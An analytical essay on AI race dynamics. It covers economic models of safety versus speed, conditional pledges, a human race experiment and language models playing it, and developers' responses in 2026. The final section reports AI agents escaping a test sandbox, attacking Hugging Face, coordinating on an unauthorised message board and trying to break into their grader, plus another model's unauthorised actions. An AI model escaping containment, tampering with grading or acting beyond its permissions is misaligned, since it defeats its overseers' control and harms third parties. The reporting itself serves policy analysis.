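The models also treat safety differently. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms can move resources from speed to safety. Gan holds safety at 5 percent, so a lab that slows can only give its spare chips to customers. The UChicago Harris article gives the direction of the response but not its size, so Gan's partial response is compatible with it. But Gan's condition shows that the direction can reverse when there are several labs and second place is still valuable.

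### The contest for the prize and the shared hazard

Gan's labs race faster than a common rule would allow because each lab wants the prize and ignores the part of its hazard that falls on the others. Gan separates these two causes by removing one at a time.

| What Gan removes | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 75% |
| The contest | 0.33% | 12% |
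| The neglect of harm to other labs | 3.1% | 33% |
| Both, as under a common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest before labs count the harm they do to one another closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If labs already count that harm, removing the contest closes only the last 39 percent. Gan averages the two to get 65 percent. The order matters because a lab that counts only a third of its hazard needs three times as much safety in return to give up the same advantage in the race.

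These shares depend on the scenario. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest explains 44 percent of the gap on average. If the chance is below about 12 percent, labs would spend more than half their compute on capability research even without a contest. The results also depend on the strength of the contest, which Gan chose to produce the assumed racing speed. At half that strength, labs would spend 8 percent of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent.

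### Open source and the White House accord

Gan finds that open source could remove both causes of racing. If every lab published its capability findings at once, all three would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also speed up everyone's arrival and raise everyone's hazard in the same proportion, so each lab would weigh the full danger against the full time gained. The labs' average research share would then fall to 0.06 percent, the same as under the common rule.

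Complete and immediate publication is a demanding condition. If labs published three months late, a lab would keep a head start that improved its odds against each rival by about 25 percent. Labs could also keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. In Gan's model, the danger comes from misaligned AI, so the model leaves out the harm that people might do with published methods. Publishing only how capable a system is, rather than research findings, can show rivals that a race is close without helping anyone catch up.

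Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on capability research and does not reduce what each lab stands to gain from speed. Its audits could still reduce the danger by raising safety spending. The table gives the chance of catastrophe if every lab must spend a given share of its compute on safety.

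| Compute spent on safety | Labs race | Common rule on capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In Gan's model, racing labs respond to the 25 percent safety requirement by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their compute, which leaves nothing for customers. Even with this response, a requirement that binds all three labs reduces the danger slightly more than one lab's near-halt does. Real labs would probably offset less of the requirement because they need revenue, whereas the modelled labs' payoffs don't include income from customers during the takeoff.

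Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge by all the labs to limit their speed would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. That follows from a model in which each lab chooses its pace once, whereas firms in the pacing models can respond to each other.

### "I will if all do"

A conditional commitment is meant to bring the benefits of a common rule without a regulator. Suppose each of three labs can adopt a safeguard that takes 3 points from that lab and gives 2 points to every lab, including itself. The table shows one lab's payoff.

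| Other labs that adopt | This lab adopts | This lab does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 2 |
| Two | 3 | 4 |

Whatever the others do, a lab gets one point more by not adopting safety measures, so nobody adopts them and each lab gets 0, although each would get 3 if all adopted them. A lab that commits alone loses one point and doesn't change what the others prefer.

Now suppose each lab can sign a pledge to adopt if all three sign. A lab that signs gets 3 if the others sign too, and otherwise gets 0 because the pledge doesn't bind it. A lab that refuses always gets 0, because its refusal cancels the deal. So signing is never worse than refusing, and it is better when both other labs sign. The pledge also raises the most a lab would give up to adopt, from 2 points if it adopts alone to 6 if its signature decides whether all three adopt.

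Economists call a pledge that takes effect only if enough others join an assurance contract. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains it with a town that needs a dike to stop a flood. If the mayor promises to start work only once enough people volunteer, nobody wastes effort, but each person still hopes others will do the work. If the mayor promises to start only if everyone volunteers, nobody can get the dike without helping to build it.

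The number of signatures required matters in the same way for the labs. *The binary conditional contribution mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) studies pledges to contribute if at least *k* people contribute in total. A unilateral commitment is a pledge with *k* = 1, and a lab that makes one can lose a point. With *k* = 2, signing is safe, because two adopters get 1 point each. But once two labs have signed, the third does better by staying out (4 points) than by joining (3).

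Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos prove in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* that if people make only risk-free pledges of a more general kind and keep adjusting them, every stable outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. But an outcome can be efficient without everyone contributing. An outcome with two adopters and a free rider is efficient, for example, because the free rider would lose a point by joining.

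An all-or-nothing pledge can also fail because labs expect each other to refuse. If signing costs 0.1 points in legal fees, it is worthwhile for any lab that sees more than about a 3 percent chance that both others will sign. But a lab that is certain another will refuse has no reason to sign, and its refusal then justifies the others' pessimism.

Tabarrok's remedy, the dominant assurance contract, pays the people who signed if the deal fails. Suppose a sponsor pays each signing lab 0.5 points if the deal fails and charges it 1 point if the deal succeeds. Before legal fees, signing is worth 2 points if the others sign and 0.5 if they don't, while refusing is worth nothing. Every lab therefore signs, and the sponsor never has to pay. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which such contracts increased the provision of public goods.

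The remedy works less well when the sponsor doesn't know how much each party values the project. Tabarrok analyses a large group whose private valuations are spread evenly between zero and a maximum. A profit-maximizing sponsor requires about half the group to accept, and the project goes ahead only half the time, even if it costs nothing to produce.

If the labs have different evidence about the safeguard, requiring every lab to sign also makes a lab that signs less exposed to the winner's curse than one that adopts alone, because the pledge binds it only if both rivals also thought the safeguard worthwhile. As with the joint pause considered earlier, though, one lab that wrongly doubts the safeguard can block the pledge.

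### Negotiating one number

Labs also have to agree on what to pledge. In climate policy, MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015) argue in *How to design climate negotiations* that a common commitment can solve the problem but individual commitments with reviews will not. They favour a global carbon price.

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested this idea in a laboratory and reported the results in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*. Groups of four people with unequal stakes negotiated binding contracts about their contributions to a shared good, a design described in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*. Negotiating one minimum contribution for everyone worked substantially better than negotiating individual contributions, as in the Paris Agreement, or a complex common formula, as in the Kyoto Protocol.

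The three-lab example suggests a reason. A lab that offers to adopt one more safeguard by itself gives up 3 points to gain 2, but if it proposes that every lab adopt one more, it gives up 3 to gain 6. AI developers currently each write their own policy with their own thresholds, but they could similarly negotiate a single cap on capability research or a single minimum for safety compute.

### A lab outside the deal

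A conditional commitment has to state which labs it covers. If it covers every lab that matters, any one of them can prevent it from taking effect, but a lab that is left out can benefit from the others' safety investments without making its own.

Gan does not calculate what happens if two labs follow the common rule's pace and the third chooses its own, but the result can be estimated from the paper's formulas. The third lab uses between 3 and 4 percent of its compute on capability research and takes about three years to finish, because it is so far ahead that it would gain little by racing. The chance of catastrophe is about 17 percent, so two restrained labs achieve most of what the common rule does. The table compares the labs' expected payoffs, with Gan's figures in multiples of a lab's base value.

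| | Three-lab example | Gan's race |
|---|---|---|
| No lab holds back | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two hold back: payoff to each of them | 1 | 0.8 |
| Two hold back: payoff to the third | 4 | 2.7 |
| All three hold back | 3 | 1.6 |

In both cases, two labs gain from a deal without the third, and the third does best by staying out. This assumes that the outsider worries about catastrophe as much as the others do. An outsider that ignored the danger would not slow down, and the two restrained labs might do worse than they would in the race.

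Labs that don't join a pause limit how long it can last, even if they are behind. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* proposes a conditional pledge among researchers rather than companies. One commenter on the proposal estimates that less trustworthy labs are two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need help from staff at xAI. On that estimate, the leading labs could pause for about two months without losing their lead.

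They could also give the outsider a reason to join. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Rivals can sometimes keep up such a pact without outside enforcement.

### Promises that nobody can check

Signing is safe only if the other signatories keep their word. If one lab signs but secretly skips the safeguard, it gets 4 points instead of 3, and each honest lab gets 1. If both of its rivals cheat, an honest lab loses a point. If each rival cheats with probability *c*, an honest lab expects 3 − 4*c* points, so it expects to lose points by signing in good faith if *c* is above 75 percent.

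Penalties can remove the temptation to cheat. Cheating gains a lab one point, so if inspectors catch a quarter of cheaters, the penalty has to be more than 4 points. *Good Agreements Make Good Friends* models promises in a population of players who meet in one-off prisoner's dilemmas. Players who ask for a promise before cooperating can drive out those who promise and then cheat, if cheaters have to pay enough compensation. The compensation has to be roughly the cost of arranging the agreement plus the cost of cooperating, or about 3.1 points in the three-lab example with legal fees.

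The condition should also depend on what rivals sign, not on what they have already done. If each lab waits for proof that the others have slowed down, none will slow down. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have a similar problem when each would rather stop second.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes a conditional statement of this kind from Anthropic. In an essay on AI that designs its own successors, the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". This is an expectation with no agreed starting date, so it gives rivals less assurance than a pledge that takes effect once everyone has signed.

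### Renegotiation and the law

An all-or-nothing pledge works because each lab believes that its refusal would end the deal. Renegotiation weakens that belief. Suppose all three labs have signed and one withdraws. The other two get nothing if the deal ends but 1 point each if they agree to carry on without the third, so they have a good reason to carry on. The lab that left then gets 4 points. If labs expect this, each wants to be the one that withdraws.

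The labs could penalize withdrawal or rule out a smaller deal in advance. But a rigid agreement would be bad if the safeguard turned out to be useless or its burden on one lab rose to 7 points, more than the 6 that lab gets when all three adopt. The labs therefore need a way to distinguish new evidence from an excuse to withdraw. Felstead reports Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. In *Coordinated Pausing*, the trigger is a model failing tests for dangerous capabilities. Its developer then pauses some of its work, and the other developers are notified and pause related work.

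Felstead argues that the features that make such a pact effective also make it legally risky in the United States. Antitrust law puts few limits on a lab that pauses on its own. But verification, duties to notify and penalties for breaking the pact are evidence of an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which courts may condemn without considering its benefits. Felstead thinks a version in which each lab contracts separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, though one lab's failed test would still restrict the others. The Supreme Court has also rejected public safety as a defence, in a case about engineers who banned competitive bidding.

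A law that required developers to stop at specified thresholds would largely remove this problem, because obeying it would not be a conspiracy. It would also prevent labs from releasing one another from the deal and bind reluctant labs within the country. It would not bind foreign developers, which is why Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause include labs in several countries.

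## What do people do in experiments when a rival chooses the unsafe option?

A pledge or pact slows an AI race only if rivals respond to it. Economists' models predict that response from assumed payoffs, and researchers can't experiment on AI companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put pairs of people in a simplified race and recorded what each did after seeing the other's choices.

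### A race for £2

Each participant represented a company competing with one other. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company one step forward and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. If both players chose Safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

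A player who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. In the 60 percent version, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything. A loser kept its earnings however often it had chosen Unsafe.

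The table gives a player's expected points in a race of average length, nine rounds, if neither player ever changes its choice.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum is 60 or 90 percent, a player does better by matching its rival, as in the earlier game of High and Low safety. When the maximum is 10 percent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones.

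Players could also mix their choices. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race where the maximum chance of a setback is 90 percent, a player who chooses Unsafe once has a 10 percent chance of a setback and earns 99 points on average, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to influence how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. People chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both versions, and their choice of gamble did not predict their play.

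The researchers added the 10 percent version after people did not behave as their model had predicted. Unsafe choices rose to 64 percent in that version. But more than two thirds of its players were from South Africa, compared with less than a quarter in the 60 percent version, and the difference in unsafe choices is not statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality and other traits.

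### The reaction to a rival's last choice

After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the rival in the previous round. Its coefficient was 0.61 or 0.64, depending on whether the regression included the player's first move. With either coefficient, the odds nearly double, so a player with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have about a 65 percent chance after the rival chose Unsafe.

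A rough calculation shows that such a reaction would fade instead of escalating. Suppose players react only to their rival's last choice, and choose Unsafe 48 percent of the time after Safe and 63 percent of the time after Unsafe. They would then choose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time overall, as in two of the three versions. One extra Unsafe choice by A would make B 15 percentage points more likely to choose Unsafe in the next round, which would make A only about 2 points more likely to do so in the round after that. A player whose rival always chose Safe would still choose Unsafe almost half the time.

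The reaction may be weaker than this. The type of regression the researchers preregistered estimates that a rival's unsafe choice raises the odds of choosing Unsafe by only about a third, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). This regression may miss part of the reaction, though, because it allows each pair its own baseline tendency towards Unsafe, and two strangers can become alike by responding to each other.

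The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, despite the paper's title. If both players chose Safe in the last round, each step a player is ahead lowers their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This estimate is barely significant, and is not significant if the regression leaves out the first move. If a player has just chosen Unsafe, being ahead slightly raises their odds of choosing it again. Players who opened with Unsafe were somewhat more likely to choose it later, though this result is only marginally significant in the full regression. Together, the factors explain little of the variation in people's choices.

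Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations. A player's choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the figures don't isolate the effect of a single Unsafe choice by the rival. An experiment in which the researchers controlled the rival's moves could measure that effect. Every player in this experiment also faced a rival and the same prize, so it can't show whether competition makes people less careful than they would be alone. The reaction may be ordinary reciprocity, because people also tend to copy each other in repeated prisoner's dilemmas that don't involve a race.

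### Races in which players copy success

The experiment grew out of evolutionary models, in which players race in pairs, compare earnings and tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than calculating a best response. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over a fixed distance in which a careless player moves *s* times as fast as a careful one but loses everything with probability *p*.

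If the prize *B* is so large that earnings along the way hardly matter, two careful players get *B*/2 each. Two careless players get (1 − *p*)*B*/2 each on average, but *s* times as quickly, so they earn *s*(1 − *p*) times as much per unit of time as careful players. The players are therefore better off if all are careful when *s*(1 − *p*) < 1, or equivalently when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Carefulness spreads only under a stricter condition. A careful player who meets a careless one gets almost nothing, while the careless one earns *s*(1 − *p*)*B*. If a player is equally likely to meet either type, being careful earns more only when *B*/2 > *s*(1 − *p*)(*B* + *B*/2), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

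When careless players move 1.5 times as fast, as in the experiment, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, the population becomes careless although everyone would earn more if all were careful. Below 33 percent, players are better off being careless, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm. Their measure of welfare counts only what the players earn, so it leaves out harm to anyone else. People behaved alike in the 60 and 90 percent versions of the experiment, although the first falls between the thresholds and the second falls above 78 percent, where the population should become careful.

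Han and colleagues also included a player who starts Safe and then copies the rival's last move. This made no difference in short races, because a careless rival is already ahead after the first round and takes the prize. In a later model, from *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), careful players can slow down careless ones, for instance by reporting them, but lose as much speed themselves. If the penalty is large enough to halt both players, carefulness spreads throughout the middle zone. Penalties can also suppress useful speed when the danger is low. Rewarding careful rivals avoids that problem.

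Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, varied who competed with whom. Careless play became much less common when a few players had many competitors and most had few, but not when everyone had the same number.

To explain their experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han used four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, starting Safe and then copying the rival, and starting Unsafe and then copying the rival. When players reliably imitate successful strategies, always Unsafe spreads at a maximum risk of 10 percent, starting Unsafe and then copying spreads at 60 percent, and starting Safe and then copying spreads at 90 percent.

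The result at 90 percent depends on an unusual rule of the game, that a setback can only hit the winner. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, the copier that starts Safe falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up. It loses the race but keeps about 17 points with no risk of a setback, whereas a player who matched the rival from the start would expect about 7.

This version of the model predicts almost entirely Unsafe play at 60 percent and almost none at 90, which is far from what people did. Fernández Domingos and Han get a closer fit by adding a lot of noise. With the best-fitting amount, a player who sees another earn 20 points more copies that player's strategy 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if their earnings were equal. The model matches the small differences between the versions, but largely because its players barely respond to their earnings.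 The fit shows that conditional strategies could produce the pattern, but it is weak evidence that they did.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the game against copies of themselves. They first tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always looked up the points for a single round correctly. But it worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 percent of the time, and expected payoffs 17 percent. A model can therefore give plausible answers in every round without keeping track of the race. Pham and colleagues did not report the same test for the seven models they compared with people, so it is unclear how well those models understood the game.

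The table shows how often each of them chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. The last column gives the strongest predictor of a player's later choices in a statistical model, with its share of the predictive weight.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Main predictor of Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Gap between the players (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk, which almost settles the choice |
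| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | Gap between the players (33%) |
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice (48%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk (35%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73 to 83% | Rival's last choice (34%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk (40%) |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to people's, but the rival's last choice accounts for only 7 percent of the weight in predicting its choices. Unlike people, Claude Opus 5 responded to the danger as the payoffs suggest, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The predictions for people and the two GPT models were at best slightly better than guessing, so their entries in the last column are the least reliable.

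The models also varied less than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Telling a model that it represented an executive with a high rather than a low appetite for risk raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own appetite for risk made almost no difference to their choices.

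In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as rivals were added, and the points for each round also changed with group size. These results are a poor guide to how companies would react to more competitors. They suggest that simulating an AI race with language models may reveal more about the chosen model and its instructions than about the race.

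### From players to companies

The participants were individuals playing for a few pounds in a task of about 20 minutes, whereas a company decides through executives, boards and lawyers, and a reputation for carelessness can follow it for years. Higher stakes could make a company take more risk than the participants did, because the prize is larger, or less risk, because it has more to lose.

Participants also knew far more about their rivals than AI developers do. After each round, the screen showed the rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk. AI developers may hear of a rival's shortcut only after an accident. If reactions depend on seeing what rivals do, companies may react less strongly, or they may react to rumours and quick releases instead.

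In the game, each player faced only the danger from their own choices. When labs share the danger, as in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a lab gains no protection by letting a rival go first. But sharing the danger would not necessarily make players more cautious. Suppose a setback to either player wiped out both players' earnings, the maximum risk was 60 percent, and the rival always chose Unsafe. Matching the rival would be worth about 11 points and staying Safe about 2. Both figures are lower than in the original game, but matching is still better because a player who stayed Safe would lose the race and still be exposed to the rival's setback.

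Few experiments come closer to the conditions companies face. Fernández Domingos and Han review research on tournaments, where people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the reward, but the results vary with the rules. The experiments by Lewis and colleagues, described earlier, included AI researchers and decisions that affected a whole group, but not a repeated race. Role-playing exercises come closer to the politics of an AI race. In one of them, Intelligence Rising, groups explore possible AI futures. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws lessons from interviews with the game's three senior facilitators. Such lessons can suggest how decision-makers might behave, but they don't measure how much more often a player chooses the unsafe option after a rival does.

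## What did developers do after the calls to slow down in September 2026?

An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 forced AI companies to decide whether to slow down when their rivals might not. During a test called ExploitGym, about 1,200 AI agents (models that take actions on their own) escaped their sealed environment. About 95 percent of them ran an unreleased research model. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face's systems. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to break into the system that was grading them.

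OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and work on Astra, and slowed its other development. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could secure its systems.

Anthropic had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), published at the start of September. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

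Two leading developers therefore invested more in safety at about the same time, as would be expected if their safety investments were strategic complements. But Anthropic also had its own reason to invest more, because in late July it had reported two incidents, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have paused if OpenAI alone had had an accident.

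### Amodei's three steps and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities: AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly aligned group of agents might do. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also thought every frontier company should "act as if" the attack had happened to it, which is an example of the information effect where the evidence is a rival's accident.

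Amodei said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thought extra time would have helped little. Current models show such behaviour, and he believed an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps, each needing more participants than the one before. In the first, a company gives outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared this to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

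Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that OpenAI would admit evaluators as well. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, so the essay may have changed the timing of his promise more than its content. A few days later, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said that companies did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting. He also said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

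Elon Musk, who heads xAI, endorsed the essay but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse, but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran a model OpenAI had not released. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. In January, Hassabis had said he thought he would back a pause if every competitor joined.

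The table shows how far each step had come by early December.

| Step | Who committed, and on what terms | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic, whatever others did; OpenAI followed the same day | METR works inside Anthropic; four groups have narrower access at OpenAI |
| Common standards and limits on pace | Nobody alone; Amodei said some forms would need government support | Six companies have agreed on controls and audits, with no limit on pace |
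| Agreement with China | Governments would have to act | A hotline for reporting incidents |

### Evaluators inside the companies

By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Under the terms reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models stay off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

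On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups can use some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview and can withhold information on security or intellectual property grounds. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's study would cover less than METR had proposed.

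The agreements give the assessors some independence. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo's terms, which bar OpenAI from asking for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may report what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. thezvi welcomes the work but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised in September.

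Anthropic's example therefore seems to have prompted a promise from OpenAI within a day, but only part of the promised access within two months. Anthropic may have had little influence even on that part. OpenAI described the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, and thezvi notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. California had also just sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", so the company had reasons to invite inspection regardless of what Anthropic did.

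In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many recruits join the company because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in it. This would make safety choices complements, since competition for recruits would encourage companies to adopt their rivals' safety practices, a channel that the race models leave out.

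The only evidence for this mechanism is Amodei's own account of his recruits. The mechanism also rewards practices that a job candidate can name, such as having evaluators, more than the details of what those evaluators may see. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much candidates care about that practice.

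### Delays that nobody else had to match

Anthropic also slowed some of its own work. In the November essay, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that no safety incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if its security is not good enough by January. The company used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems. It also stopped using each new frontier model to improve future ones for the first 14 days, and paused general releases of new frontier models. By contrast, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* recounts that in February an executive explained the end of the company's old pledge by saying that unilateral commitments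 made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up as much as half its lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic still kept to its delay, which the race effect alone would not predict.

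Anthropic may have lost less time than the length of the delay suggests. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued during the delay and will make up some of the lost time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Anthropic's products arrived on schedule, with one new model in September and two in November. Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, so the essay presented as leadership a delay that the prospectus had listed as a risk. No outsider saw the original start date, but Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's staff might be able to check the new date, but a rival that wanted to respond to the delay would have had to take Anthropic's word for it.

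In an essay on 30 November, OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI added that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards. It decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, changes over time. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ. Publishing it helps others judge how fast OpenAI is progressing, but in a close and decisive race, this evidence about capability could also make rivals hurry.

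Anthropic's waiting period is a rare case where what a developer does alone can be compared with what it wants from everyone. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to build its successors, and Amodei asked Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days. If a developer trained a new frontier model every four months and the wait delayed the next one by its full length, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by 12 percent and 60 to 90 days by 50 to 75 percent. The actual increases would be lower, because older models can keep working during the wait.

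A developer that will accept a delay four to six times longer if its rivals accept it too is behaving as the prisoner's dilemma predicts. But asking for a law is much easier than obeying one, so Anthropic might accept less than the 60 to 90 days. It might also delay more than 14 days on its own, since Amodei said the company might lengthen the period.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House also calls the Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, the chipmaker.

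The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised to put in place:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
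3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. They acknowledged that governments might later turn the steps into law, and promised to carry them out either way.

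The accord doesn't limit the speed of development or penalize companies that break the accord. Under its four layers, a company must fix any fault an auditor finds but need not stop training. News reports called the accord "morally binding", a phrase that does not appear in its commitments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads the accord as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, likes that approach but finds that it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Gan's calculation, described earlier, also implies that the race would continue if audits came without a limit on pace.

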